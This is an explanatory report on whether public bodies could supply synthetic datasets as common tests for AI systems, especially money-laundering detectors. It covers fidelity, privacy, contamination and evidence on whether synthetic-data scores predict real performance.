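# Could public bodies supply synthetic datasets for testing AI systems?

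## What synthetic test data is and how it is used

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones, such as bank transactions, patient histories or census returns. The program that produces them, called the generator, may be a statistical model, a simulation or a language model. Statistical offices, health agencies and financial regulators already make such records, mainly so that researchers and software developers can work without seeing private details. One proposal is for public bodies to also supply synthetic records to everyone as a common test for AI systems, from fraud detectors to chatbots.

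Synthetic test data is useful where real data can't be shared, as in detecting money laundering. Suppose a firm of ten people has written a program that flags bank transactions that look like attempts to disguise criminal money. A bank might buy it, but first wants proof that it works, which requires running it on transactions where somebody already knows which ones were criminal. No bank may hand over its customers' records for that. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study of 180 million transactions from a major Italian bank, but apparently only the researchers who wrote the study could use the data. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found the same problem with access to data in its pilot programmes, and it was worst for new entrants to the market, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA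 publishes feedback statement on synthetic data call for input* (2023). The FCA has since built a synthetic dataset, partly so that vendors without privileged access to live banking data can show that their tools work, as Gosland, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*.

### How a test set scores a system

A test set is a collection of records with known answers that the developer has kept out of training. Someone runs the system on the records, compares its output with the answers and calculates a score. Suppose the test set holds 100,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering. The small firm's detector flags 200 transactions, and 80 of those are laundering. It has caught 80% of the laundering (its recall), and 40% of its alerts are right (its precision). The F1 score, a common way to combine the two, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision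 + recall), here about 0.53 out of 1. Plain accuracy would be useless, because a program that never flags anything gets 99.9% of these transactions right.

A benchmark is a test set together with its scoring rules. Two firms can compare their scores only if both calculated them in the same way on the same records.

The test records have to stay out of training because a system is very likely to do better on records it has learned from than on new ones. Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Synthetic Data*, an explainer from the Alan Turing Institute. A detector trained on those 100 laundering transactions might recognise all 100 and miss the next one. So developers hold some records back, which *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) describes as the prevailing way to test in machine learning. In *TransXion*, a money-laundering benchmark, Chen, Li and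 colleagues (2026) sort their transactions by date and use the earliest 60% for training, the next 20% for validation (choosing the system's settings) and the last 20% for the test. Splitting by date matches how a detector is used in practice, where it always faces transactions later than the ones it learned from.

### Training, checking software and judging performance

People use synthetic data for several jobs, and data that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

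Developers may train a system on synthetic data when real examples are scarce. Simulated examples differ from real ones, so adding them can make the system worse, and *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) concludes that only a test on real data can reliably show whether they help. A developer who has some real records to test on can therefore detect bad synthetic training data.

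Programmers also use synthetic records to check that software runs at all, meaning that it accepts the file and does not crash on a missing date of birth. Jordon and colleagues note that these records must make sense but need not be statistically accurate. Producing records that make sense still takes some care. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (Tammisto, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looks at Estonia, where government bodies exchange data over a shared network. It found that the available test records are often incomplete or impossible in real life, and that one institution's records often fail to match another's. Simple placeholders are usually enough, though, and Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, consider fitting a model to real records an unjustifiable cost for most software testing.

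Public test data would be used for a harder task, judging how well a system performs. Synthetic data is suitable for comparing systems, according to Jordon and colleagues, if a model A that beats model B on the synthetic data also beats it on the real data. Nobody can confirm this from the synthetic records alone. When synthetic data serves as the test, errors in the data become errors in the score, and no later test will catch them unless someone arranges one. Jordon and colleagues want a final evaluation on real data for any tool that is going into real use.

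### How to make it

One way to make synthetic data is to fit a statistical model to real records, called the source data. This model, the generator, estimates patterns such as the spread of ages or how employment varies with age, and draws new records from those estimates. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) did this with about 55 million rows and 60 columns of census returns linked to death registrations, as its Data Science Campus describes in *Synthesising the linked 2011 Census and deaths dataset while preserving its confidentiality*. In banking, *AMLgentex* (2025) cites SynthAML, a dataset of 16 million transactions that its makers tuned on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord.

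Fitting a generator requires lawful access to the source data, and usually some protection such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the release. The resulting data typically loses some of the relationships in the source. Turner and colleagues point out that if the model treats every column separately, no valid correlations between columns survive. The FCA's generator produced each transaction independently, so it struggled to reproduce behaviour that unfolds over a sequence of payments. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) add in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that in general neither the maker nor the user knows which properties of the source data have carried over. They are discussing statistical analysis, but the problem also affects testing, because a detector that relies on a lost pattern will score worse than it should.

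Simulation from expert rules uses no source records. AMLworld, the simulator that Altman and colleagues built, contains artificial people, companies and banks. Salaries arrive weekly, fortnightly or monthly, companies pay their suppliers, and a few people launder income from smuggling, extortion or other crimes. Statistical distributions govern all this behaviour, and the modellers adjust the settings if, for example, the simulated people make too many transactions per month. The data contains no real customers, so none can be exposed. However, the method depends on good knowledge of how the world works, and it fails where that knowledge fails. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, observe that a simulation based on the rules of a game or the law of gravity can be reliable with almost no collected data. Criminal behaviour is harder to predict, so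 a simulation of money laundering is less certain to be reliable.

Some researchers would not call all of this synthetic data. Turner and colleagues reserve the term for records generated by a model fitted to individual real records, and call records built from summary statistics and expert knowledge "simulated". Jordon and colleagues include any data generated by a purpose-built model or algorithm for a data-science task. Their broader definition suits a discussion of testing better, since simulators produced several of the public money-laundering datasets.

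Neither method establishes which answers are right. A bank's real records identify only the laundering it caught, so a detector that finds a case the bank missed is marked wrong. Test-makers therefore plant known cases among generated ordinary activity. AMLworld, for example, tracks illicit money from its origin through every later transfer and labels each transfer. Planting cases requires experts who can describe typologies (recognised patterns of criminal behaviour), such as splitting payments to stay below a reporting threshold. It cannot cover methods that no expert has noticed.

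Planted cases can also be too regular, so that a detector learns little beyond the template. Chen and colleagues tested XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on several datasets. Its F1 score was 0.92 on AMLSim, an older simulated dataset with template cases, and 0.24 on their own TransXion, where a program had altered the planted cases to make them harder to detect. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the templates alone. In a more controlled comparison, the team kept AMLworld's background transactions and changed only the planted cases. XGBoost's score fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38, while the score of a neural network that uses the pattern of links between accounts fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The choice of planted cases therefore affects scores, though probably by less than the gap between AMLSim and TransXion suggests. None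 of these figures comes from a bank's live transactions, so they don't show whether the tests are harder or easier than real detection.

A language model can write test cases for systems that work with text. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, worked with social workers in American schools who describe a classroom incident to a chatbot, such as a child who keeps biting his peers, and ask for questions to raise with the teacher. A language model can write many such descriptions quickly, but they are often unrealistic, repetitive or off the subject. The researchers first had experts provide sample prompts and fill in a form covering who uses the system, what ability the test should measure and what each case must contain. Six social workers found the resulting cases more realistic than those generated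 from a short description and a few examples, although each saw only five cases from each method.

*SynAE* (2026) warns that a synthetic test case for AI agents that operate other software may look convincing on a quick reading but call on a tool that does not exist. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) defends invented therapy conversations on ethical grounds, because nobody should expose people in distress to a possibly unsafe system just to get a score. It also grants that it is reasonable to doubt whether text from one language model can rigorously test another.

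Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested that doubt in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara and score all three models' translations into English. Each model ranked itself first. When an independent program did the scoring, the self-preference shrank by more than four-fifths for Claude but only by about a fifth for GPT, so a model can gain an advantage just by writing the test. This is probably because each model's passages resemble one another, even across topics, and suit the model that wrote them. The effect should be smaller in languages that the models know well. A public body could reduce it further by drawing test cases from several models and using a separate scorer.

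### Low and high fidelity

Fidelity is how closely synthetic data reproduces the patterns of the source data. Low-fidelity data copies only the format, or the format plus the distribution of each variable by itself. High-fidelity data also copies relationships between variables. The table below shows invented patients. Both halves contain the same ages, sexes, diagnoses and medicines, in different combinations.

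| Level | Age | Sex | Diagnosis | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fidelity | 6 | F | Alzheimer's disease | Folic acid |
| Low fidelity | 31 | M | Type 2 diabetes | Donepezil |
| Low fidelity | 58 | M | Pregnancy | Salbutamol inhaler |
| Low fidelity | 79 | F | Asthma | Metformin |
| High fidelity | 6 | M | Asthma | Salbutamol inhaler |
| High fidelity | 31 | F | Pregnancy | Folic acid |
| High fidelity | 58 | F | Type 2 diabetes | Metformin |
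| High fidelity | 79 | M | Alzheimer's disease | Donepezil |

A programmer checking that a hospital's software loads the file could use either half. But a system that predicts a patient's diagnosis from the other three columns can do no better than guess on low-fidelity records, however good it is, because age, sex and medicine carry no information about the diagnosis there. The UK Statistics Authority's *Synthetic Data and Ethics* accordingly lists robust testing of complicated AI models among the uses of high-fidelity data, and keeps low-fidelity data for jobs like developing code and planning research.

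An ONS working paper divides fidelity into six levels. One of the lower levels requires only that each record be plausible, with no employed infants unless the original data has some. That rule would remove the pregnant man from the table, but it would not reproduce how often people with diabetes take metformin. Disclosure risk rises with fidelity, so the data that is best for judging a system is also the hardest to release. The risk ranges from none for a file with only the right format to "extremely high" for a near-replica, which the ONS would expect to find only inside a secure research facility.

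### Ways of supplying it

The simplest way to supply a test is to publish it as an open download. Anyone can download the AMLworld and TransXion datasets, and anyone who finds a mistake in them can report it. But the answers are public too, and may end up in a system's training data, which is known as contamination.

A supplier can use a contract to limit who gets a dataset. The FCA, for example, gives its dataset only to firms taking part in a particular event, for the length of that event and under contractual obligations. The supplier then knows who holds the records and can forbid certain uses, but the firms still see the records and can adjust their products to fit them.

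In a sequestered test, the tester keeps the data secret so that developers cannot train on it. The small firm would send its detector to the regulator, which would run it and return a score. But the regulator needs staff and computers to run other people's software, the firm has to trust the regulator with its product, and outsiders cannot check the data for errors such as pregnant men. Sequestering also weakens the argument for artificial records, since a tester with lawful access to real ones might use those instead.

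A supplier can combine these arrangements. Jordon and colleagues describe a tournament in which many developers start with a heavily protected synthetic dataset, and the best few then work with less protected data in a more secure setting, with further rounds if necessary. The ten-person firm could enter the first round without any bank's permission.

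## Three views on what governments should supply

People who want governments to help test AI systems disagree about what governments should supply. Some want public bodies to share data as widely as the law allows. Others want them to keep the test data secret and run the tests themselves. A more cautious group would use synthetic data only for practice, and would judge systems on real records inside a secure facility. Few of the proposals deal specifically with synthetic test data. Several concern real data, or training rather than testing, so their arguments don't always apply to a shared synthetic test.

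### Supply the data widely

Public bodies hold, or can obtain, records that nobody else can collect. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, wants the White House to direct federal agencies to gather and share such data in fields like agriculture, education and law enforcement, because large pools of data are difficult and costly for developers to build. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, would work with police and civil society groups on shared, representative sets of faces for developers of face recognition. The recommendation goes back to a 2018 report by Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation. It covers both training and validation data, but is about data in general rather than synthetic data. A shared collection of real faces would raise the privacy problems that synthetic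 records are supposed to avoid.

In finance, the European Commission's *Data Hub* already gives participating firms synthetic versions of supervisory data (the information that regulators collect from financial companies) for testing new products and training models. No start-up could collect this data by itself. As of September 2025, most of the Hub's data came from credit agencies, according to ESMA's *Summary of Conclusions* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of European financial authorities. The Commission was asking other authorities to contribute, and some asked whether they could see a demonstration before committing. Access is also narrower than the Commission once intended. Di Girolamo, Hledik and Pagano (2024), in *Synthetic data in the Data Hub of the Digital Finance Platform*, tested a synthetic dataset that was due to become open data, but firms that use the Hub may not share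 its datasets outside their own organisation.

Supporters of wide supply also want to help small firms compete. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found that about 8% of firms used AI in 2023, compared with 29% of large firms. Lack of data is surely only one reason for the gap. The OECD's *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data* recommends that data be "as open as possible", and closed only as needed to protect interests such as privacy and national security. This principle covers all kinds of data, and the OECD mostly has training AI systems in mind. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Italian Financial Markets* addresses testing more directly, suggesting that Italian authorities could share datasets so that financial firms can test their models safely, and that they should encourage smaller firms to take part. It leaves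 open whether the datasets would be synthetic.

The most detailed plan comes from the City of London Corporation, the local authority for London's financial district. The Global City's *Unlocking AI Skills in Financial and Professional Services* (2025) proposes a shared store of synthetic transactions, customer accounts and loan applications on the FCA's Digital Sandbox, an online testing service that already offers more than 300 datasets. A central store would spread the cost across the industry and help small firms, which often can't afford such data or find enough of it. Setting it up would cost roughly £585,000 to £620,000, although the items in the budget add up to only £435,000 at the low end. Running costs would be extra.

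However, the City's plan is for teaching people. Someone on a course might build a fraud detector with the data, but nobody would buy it because of its score there. A few unrealistic transactions would therefore do less harm than in a test, where they could put the wrong product first. The argument for having a regulator as host also applies to testing, because firms see regulators as neutral and may be more willing to contribute data to a platform that a regulator oversees. People in the industry also warned the City's researchers that if the data were poor, word would spread and there might be no second chance, which would be an even greater concern for a test.

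The FCA says it offers synthetic data so that firms can try out new technology safely and responsibly, in a collection of articles from Eurofi (2024), a European think tank on financial regulation. A-Team Insight's *FCA and Turing Institute Collaborate on Synthetic Data to Advance AML Detection* describes the FCA's dataset for testing money-laundering detectors, which is probably the closest thing so far to a synthetic test from a government body.

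The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) would help others make synthetic data. The Commission is setting up "data labs", service centres that connect data holders with AI developers. These would provide tools and expertise for generating and checking synthetic data for training and testing. The Commission will also consult on a voluntary certification scheme and look into a "synthetic data factory", which would offer powerful computers for generating large datasets. Most of its case for synthetic data is about training, for example in research on rare diseases, where real examples are scarce. If every firm used a data lab to make its own test, the scores would not be comparable, so the labs would serve this view fully only if they also produced common datasets.

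*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* makes the clearest argument for an open synthetic test, though its researchers are promoting two datasets their own group built. They want every AI therapy system to pass synthetic tests of safety and quality before anyone tries it on patients, just as a drug must pass laboratory and animal studies before human trials. Since the invented conversations contain no patient data, anyone can distribute them without the usual restrictions from American health-privacy law and ethics boards. A common test would let a clinic compare products from a large company and a ten-person firm on the same cases. But a drug that passes animal studies must still go through human trials, so the drug analogy supports using synthetic data as an early filter rather than as the final test. The researchers recommend adding small samples of real, anonymized transcripts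 in future.

### Keep the data and run the test

Publishing a test risks contamination, but if the test is entirely secret, outsiders have to take the tester's word for what it measures. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content consists of the questions, the correct answers, the rule for deciding whether an output matches an answer, and the method of combining the results into a score. The design consists of a definition of the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that scores reflect that ability.

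In a money-laundering test, the content would be the transactions, the labels that mark the criminal ones and the scoring formula. The design might include a statement that the test measures how well a detector finds criminals who split payments to stay below a reporting threshold, and a study of whether detectors that scored well later caught more of these criminals at real banks. A bank could use the design to judge whether the test suits its needs without seeing any of the test transactions.

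Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college admissions exam, as a model. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' college grades. Questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI systems than when testing students, who forget most of them and can't tell many people about the rest. Many chatbots run only on their developer's computers, so the tester has to send every question to the developer, who may record it and train on it later. The tester has to keep replacing the questions as a result. A fraud detector that runs on the regulator's machines avoids this problem because the test transactions stay on those machines.

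The design should be public partly because a test's name can mislead. A "general intelligence" test might consist mostly of programming questions, and users would not know unless the tester described what it measures. Private testers may also have conflicts of interest. Scale AI runs a secret benchmark called SEAL and also prepares training data for AI developers, so its clients may have trained on tasks that resemble the test. A public body with nothing to sell attracts less of this suspicion, and the researchers rate organisational trust as high for NIST's face recognition tests, which use secret images.

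The researchers are less clear about who should see the scoring rules. They count the rules as content, which they say should be private, because developers can exploit a public formula. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous pairs of answers, ranks systems by such a formula, and developers can aim for a high ranking instead of making a better chatbot. But elsewhere the researchers include scoring methods in the design, which they say should be public. The difference would matter if a regulator used the test to decide which products may be sold, because a firm that failed would find it hard to appeal against a formula it had never seen.

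Supporters of full openness reject the compromise because they think any hidden part favours those with privileged access. They argue that test-makers should deal with contamination by continually adding new material. Others reject it because they consider secrecy the only way to get a meaningful score, and they care less about whether outsiders can reproduce it. Truong and colleagues' proposal is reasonable but mostly untried. They base it on theoretical models and case studies, and they concede that none of the benchmarks they examined fully follows it.

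It also concerns benchmarks in general, regardless of who runs them or what they contain. Synthetic records would be most useful where the tester has no lawful access to real ones or often needs new material. A generator can produce a new test set for each round without changing the published design. The researchers mention benchmarks that already create new questions from templates, mainly to avoid giving any system the same question twice.

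An earlier American proposal would have the government do the testing itself. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, published it in 2022 with the Federation of American Scientists. It calls for a testbed, probably at NIST, for AI systems that federal agencies buy to serve the public. An agency would submit each system with a description of its purpose, its training data and the people it affects. Researchers from several fields would then decide how to test it and write a report card covering the results, how the system could fail and how to monitor it in use. The proposal cites a study of approved medical devices that detect collapsed lungs, which were highly accurate at one clinic and less so at another. A developer's own results may therefore not hold for a new group of patients.

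The proposal doesn't mention synthetic data, and it rejects a uniform test because AI systems have different uses. An agency would learn a lot about one system from report cards based on different tests, but it couldn't use them to rank competing products. The testbed would also not help a small firm that sells to banks unless the government opened it to private buyers. Its supporters could reply that a test designed for one use is more informative than a common score. That is probably true for a chatbot that advises benefit claimants, but it is less convincing for fraud detectors, which mostly do the same job.

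### Rehearse on synthetic data, judge on real records

Support for the cautious view is strongest among organisations that look after government records. Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK) is a publicly funded body that helps researchers use such records. In 2021 it commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to ask government departments about synthetic data. The consultants advised ADR UK to encourage departments to share low-fidelity data with each other and with researchers (ADR UK, 2023). They also suggested a repository that government analysts and accredited researchers could use without proposing a specific project. According to Raab (2026), in *It does what it says on the tin*, ADR UK now recommends that data owners release low-fidelity data.

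A researcher would use a low-fidelity file to learn the format and write code while waiting for access to the real records. ADR UK's *Considerations for the provision of synthetic forms of secure data* (2025) lists training, collaboration, planning research and developing tools as suitable uses. The final analysis takes place in a trusted research environment, a secure facility where people work under supervision without internet access and staff check every result before it leaves.

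The main reason for choosing low-fidelity data is that its privacy risk is easy to check. If a generator copies each column separately, the data owner can look through the columns for rare values that might identify someone. High-fidelity data is harder to assess because the owner has to guess what a skilled attacker could work out from combinations of values. Raab points out that some proposed risk measures consider only a naive intruder who mistakes the synthetic records for real ones. AI tools that collect information from the internet also give real attackers more to work with. Raab finds it understandable that British data owners would rather not take this on.

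Another reason is that a high-fidelity dataset is usually useful only for the application it was built for, or for simple jobs that low-fidelity data could do anyway. The UK Data Service's *Not real*, an article about an ADR UK-funded project, makes this argument and concludes that general-purpose high-fidelity datasets don't exist. This is a good argument against publishing one synthetic population to test everything from fraud detectors to medical software. It is weaker against a test for a single task, since a regulator could decide in advance which patterns a money-laundering test needs and check that the generator reproduces them.

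Supporters also worry about public trust. *Listening to the Public*, in the International Journal of Population Data Science, describes online workshops that Cardiff University researchers held in the summer of 2024, again with ADR UK funding. The 39 participants were members of the public, too few to represent the country, and most knew little or nothing about synthetic data beforehand. The resulting advice, in Cardiff University's *Making Synthetic Data Work for Everyone*, is to tell people that synthetic data is for training and writing code, and that real policy decisions always rely on real data. A government that made this promise and then approved medical software based on invented patients would be breaking it, or at least stretching it.

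ADR UK's recommendation covers statistical research, not the testing of AI systems. For testing, Jordon and colleagues call for a final evaluation on real data in their explainer. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, also consider testing on real data essential, though they are discussing systems trained on synthetic records. The European Commission plans AI screening centres that would validate diagnostic tools using the European Health Data Space, the EU's new system for sharing health records. Researchers and companies will be able to use most health data through this system only from March 2029, when it opens to uses beyond patient care.

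Under this procedure, the ten-person firm would first use a low-fidelity file from a bank or regulator to check that its detector loads the data and runs. It would then take the detector to a secure facility to be scored on real transactions. The firm would avoid wasting expensive time there on trivial errors, and the bank would get a result based on real customers' behaviour. But the low-fidelity file would not help the firm train or improve its detector, so it would still need other data for that.

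Getting into a secure facility can also take a long time. The *Synthetic Data Adoption Group Charter* (2026) from DARE UK, a programme for secure research on sensitive data, adds that many facilities lack the skills and tools to produce or assess synthetic data and have no shared rules for it. Even the benefits of rehearsal need more evidence. According to ADR UK's *Exploring the potential of synthetic data*, a workshop it held in May 2025 called for more examples to test the value of synthetic data.

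Raab thinks low-fidelity data is too limited for planning research or teaching, and suggests a middle way. Her method counts how many people fall into each combination of two characteristics, such as widowed and living in five or more rooms, raises every count to the next multiple of ten and generates new records from the altered tables. She tried it on 51,064 heads of household in Edinburgh from the 1901 census. Models that predicted which households employed servants gave broadly similar results on the synthetic and real records. This is a single example with only eleven variables, and the privacy risk still needs checking. If the method works more widely, data owners could release data that preserves some real relationships without having to assess a complicated generator. That would make rehearsal more useful, although detecting money laundering often depends on sequences of payments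 that such tables don't contain.

### The points in dispute

The views differ mainly on five questions. The table shows what each one has to assume.

| Question | Supply the data widely | Keep the data and run the test | Rehearse, then judge on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do scores on synthetic data predict real performance? | Yes, at least well enough to rank systems | Yes, unless the hidden records are real | No need, but the real records must have reliable answers |
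| Can the data protect privacy? | Yes, even when it is realistic enough for a test | Yes, if the tester keeps its records secure | Yes, if the practice data is low-fidelity and the facility is secure |
| Does the test stay useful after publication? | Yes, or new versions can replace it in time | No need, as long as the content stays secret | No need, because the published data is not the test |
| Will developers game the test? | Rarely, or in ways that others can detect | Not much, if they can't see the content | Not much, if they get few attempts on the same records |
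| Will someone maintain it? | A public body will correct and update the data | A public body will run the tests and replace old content | Data owners will staff the facilities and let developers in |

Wide supply depends most on the first answer. The researchers who worked with school social workers warn that a synthetic test that poorly reflects real use may hide a system's failures or lead people to the wrong conclusions. Publishing such a test would pass the same mistake on to everyone. A bank choosing between two detectors needs only a correct ranking, but a regulator setting a pass mark needs roughly accurate scores, which are harder to achieve. Real records can also mislead, because a result from one hospital may not hold at another, and a bank's records label only the laundering that somebody caught.

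On privacy, supporters of wide supply could avoid much of the difficulty by using a simulator, provided that they trust its rules.

Secrecy helps prevent both contamination from published test data, which can be accidental, and deliberate gaming. Developers can still game a secret test, though, by submitting many versions of a system and learning something from each score. This applies to real records in a secure facility as much as to hidden synthetic ones.

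All three views require ongoing funding. The Global City expects its synthetic store to need a small permanent team, partly to generate new data so that models don't overfit to a fixed dataset. It also expects the FCA to disclaim responsibility if a model trained on the data fails in real use. That may be acceptable for a course, but a bank that bought a detector because of its score on an official test would probably expect more from the regulator. Oliver (2026), in *Guiding principles for the provision of synthetic data*, reports that inconsistent provision of low-fidelity data already undermines trust. The UK Data Service wants data owners to adopt shared quality checklists and clear labels for such data. Those would cost much less than running a secure facility, where staff would also have to learn to test commercial software.

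## Whether a score on synthetic data predicts performance on real cases

A synthetic test can predict real performance in two ways. It can predict the score, so that a detector that catches 84% of the fraud in a synthetic dataset also catches about 84% at a bank. It can also predict the ranking, so that the detector with the higher synthetic score is the better one in practice. A test can do either without the other. If the synthetic cases are slightly too easy for every detector, all the scores will be too high, but the ranking may still be correct. If two detectors are almost equally good, scores that are accurate to within a couple of points can still put them in the wrong order.

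### How far a score can be off

How much the scores on synthetic and real data can differ is limited by how much the synthetic records differ from the real ones. Statisticians measure the difference between the records with the total variation distance. Any group of records, such as criminal transfers above £9,000, makes up some share of the real data and some share of the synthetic data. The total variation distance is the largest difference between those two shares across all possible groups. It is 0 if the two datasets follow exactly the same patterns and 1 if they have nothing in common.

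A system's error rate, written as a number between 0 and 1, is the share of records that it gets wrong. Those records are themselves a group, so their real and synthetic shares can't differ by more than the largest difference:

|real error − synthetic error| ≤ total variation distance

If the distance is 0.05, a detector that misclassifies 10% of synthetic records will misclassify between 5% and 15% of real ones, apart from chance variation in a small test. The same limit applies to the share of fraud that a detector catches, if the distance is measured only between real fraud and synthetic fraud. It does not apply directly to the F1 score, which isn't an average over records.

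Suppose that 60% of real fraud cases involve stolen cards and 40% involve fake invoices. In the synthetic set, the split is 90% to 10%, perhaps because the experts who planted the cases knew more about stolen cards. Within each type, the synthetic cases are perfectly realistic.

| | Type A caught | Type B caught | Score on synthetic set | Score in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 90% | 30% | 84% | 66% |
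| Detector 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Detector 1 scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% on the synthetic set, but 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% on real cases. Detector 2 scores 70% on both, so a bank that trusted the synthetic test would buy Detector 1, which performs worse on real cases.

The distance here is 0.3, the difference between 90% and 60%, so a score could be wrong by up to 30 points. Detector 1's score is wrong by 18. Two detectors' scores can move in opposite directions, so only a lead of more than 60 points would guarantee that their ranking holds on real cases, and detector 1 leads by 14. These limits are for the worst case, though. Detectors with similar strengths and weaknesses tend to gain or lose together, so their ranking can stay the same even when their scores are wrong.

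The supplier could prevent this mistake by publishing a separate score for each type of fraud. A bank could then weight the scores by its own mix of fraud types, and would find that detector 1 is better only if type A makes up more than two-thirds of its fraud. But the bank would have to know its mix, including the fraud it has missed, and the synthetic cases within each type would have to be realistic.

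The limit is also hard to use, because nobody can calculate the distance without the real data, and comparing whole distributions is very difficult even with it. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* proves a related limit that counts only the differences that affect a given system's error. The researchers also ran a simulation in which they moved the generator away from the truth by a known amount. Their estimate of a model's error was 1.5 points too low with a perfect generator and 3.7 points too low with the worst one.

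### Tests generated from real records

Many people train a model on one part of a synthetic dataset and test it on the other, as they would with real data. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) tried this with five datasets, including records of American prostate cancer patients and of people with Covid-19. They fitted CTGAN, a neural network that imitates tables of data, to some of the real records, then trained a prediction model on its output. The average score was 0.841 on synthetic records and 0.738 on real ones.

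Both the size and the direction of the error varied a lot. On one simple artificial dataset, the model scored 0.82 on synthetic records and 0.51 on real ones, about what guessing would achieve. On census records of income, the two scores were almost identical. For Covid-19, the synthetic score was too low, at 0.83 compared with 0.91 on real records. A user therefore couldn't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

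The scores were usually too high because the training and test records came from the same generator. If the generator produces a pattern that isn't in the real data, for example that patients in their sixties nearly always survive, the model learns it in training, and predictions based on it are then marked correct in the test.

The ranking of the seven kinds of model tested on the prostate cancer data also changed. Logistic regression, a simple and old method, ranked first on real patients but fourth on synthetic ones, while XGBoost rose from fourth to first. The researchers attribute this to complex models being better at copying the generator's mistakes. The top four synthetic scores were within 0.02 of each other and varied much more than that between runs, so their exact order means little, but the test still failed to identify the best model.

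The researchers recovered the correct order by fitting several generators separately, then training on data from one and testing on data from the others. With 20 generators, the average score was 0.724, which was slightly too low. A public body could publish several datasets from separately fitted generators, as the researchers recommend. This would not correct mistakes that all the generators share, such as failing to reproduce a type of fraud, and each extra generator uses up some of the privacy budget.

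A firm that trains its detector on real records avoids part of the problem, because the detector has never seen the generator's mistakes. But its score on synthetic data can still be misleading. In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, researchers trained eight kinds of model on real records from a Portuguese bank to predict which customers would open a fixed-term savings account. The models' true error rates were between 9.4% and 11.7%, but their error rates on synthetic customers were between 18.4% and 24.3%. The decision tree had the lowest true error and the highest synthetic error, so the synthetic test ranked the best model last, though the true errors were so close that the models were hard to separate. The same procedure worked much better on American census data, where every synthetic error was within three percentage points of the true error and the best model ranked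 first.

These conditions were favourable because the team had fitted CTGAN to the same large set of real records that they used to calculate the true errors. When they fitted it to a sample of only 500 bank customers that contained far too many buyers, one model's estimated error on the synthetic data was 46.5%, compared with a true error of 10.5%.

The team's own method was much more accurate. It starts from a few hundred real records with known answers, selects synthetic records close to them and calculates a figure that the true error probably exceeds. For the bank data, this figure was less than three points below the true error for every model. However, because the figure is only a minimum, it can show that a detector is bad but not that it is good, which is what a buyer wants to know. The method also helps mainly when the real records are unrepresentative. If the 500 records were a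 fair sample, counting a model's mistakes on them would usually estimate an error rate of 10% to within about three points, without any synthetic data.

Synthetic data can give a more accurate score than real data when the real test set contains very few people from some group. A set of 2,100 people might include only about 20 from a small ethnic minority, and a score based on 20 people depends largely on chance. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) fitted a generator to the whole real test set and used it to produce many more members of each small group. This can work because the generator applies patterns from the full population to the minority. They then checked the scores against those from a much larger set of real people. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error fell from about 20 points with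 the real test set to about 12 with synthetic data. An error of 12 points is still too large for deciding whether a system passes.

The size of the error also depended heavily on the generator. The estimate for the smallest racial group in the census data was wrong by about 1 point with CTGAN, but by 26 and 38 points with two other generators. Even with CTGAN, the estimate for the second-largest group was wrong by nearly 18 points. One of the other two generators scored only slightly worse than CTGAN on the usual measures of similarity to real data, so a supplier could easily publish a poor test without realizing it.

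The same team tried to predict how seven models trained on American prostate cancer patients would perform on British ones. They gave the generator the British figures for up to four characteristics, and it filled in the rest from American patterns. The predicted accuracy was wrong by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 points when accuracy on American patients was used as the prediction, and the synthetic data ranked the models correctly. The method is a more elaborate version of reweighting the two types of fraud. It works only if the remaining characteristics depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries, and it failed when the team used only one British characteristic.

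All these successes required real data. In the study of small groups, van Breugel and colleagues fitted their generator to the real test set, and the method for estimating true error needs several hundred real records with answers. A ten-person firm that wants to sell to banks has no such records. It has only the dataset it downloaded, so it can't tell whether the scores will be nearly right, as with the census data, or badly wrong, as with the Portuguese bank. The methods are therefore mainly useful to organisations that already hold data. For example, a health regulator whose data include few patients from some minority could use them to extend its own test.

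### Checking the test itself

The supplier could check on behalf of all users whether scores on its synthetic data predict performance on real cases, but it would need a different check from the one that makers of synthetic data often use. That check, called "train on synthetic, test on real", provides little evidence on this question because it never uses the synthetic records as a test. Makers train a model on the synthetic data, score it on real records and compare it with a model trained on real data. If the two do about equally well, the synthetic data contains most of the patterns that the model needs, which is good evidence that the data is suitable for training.

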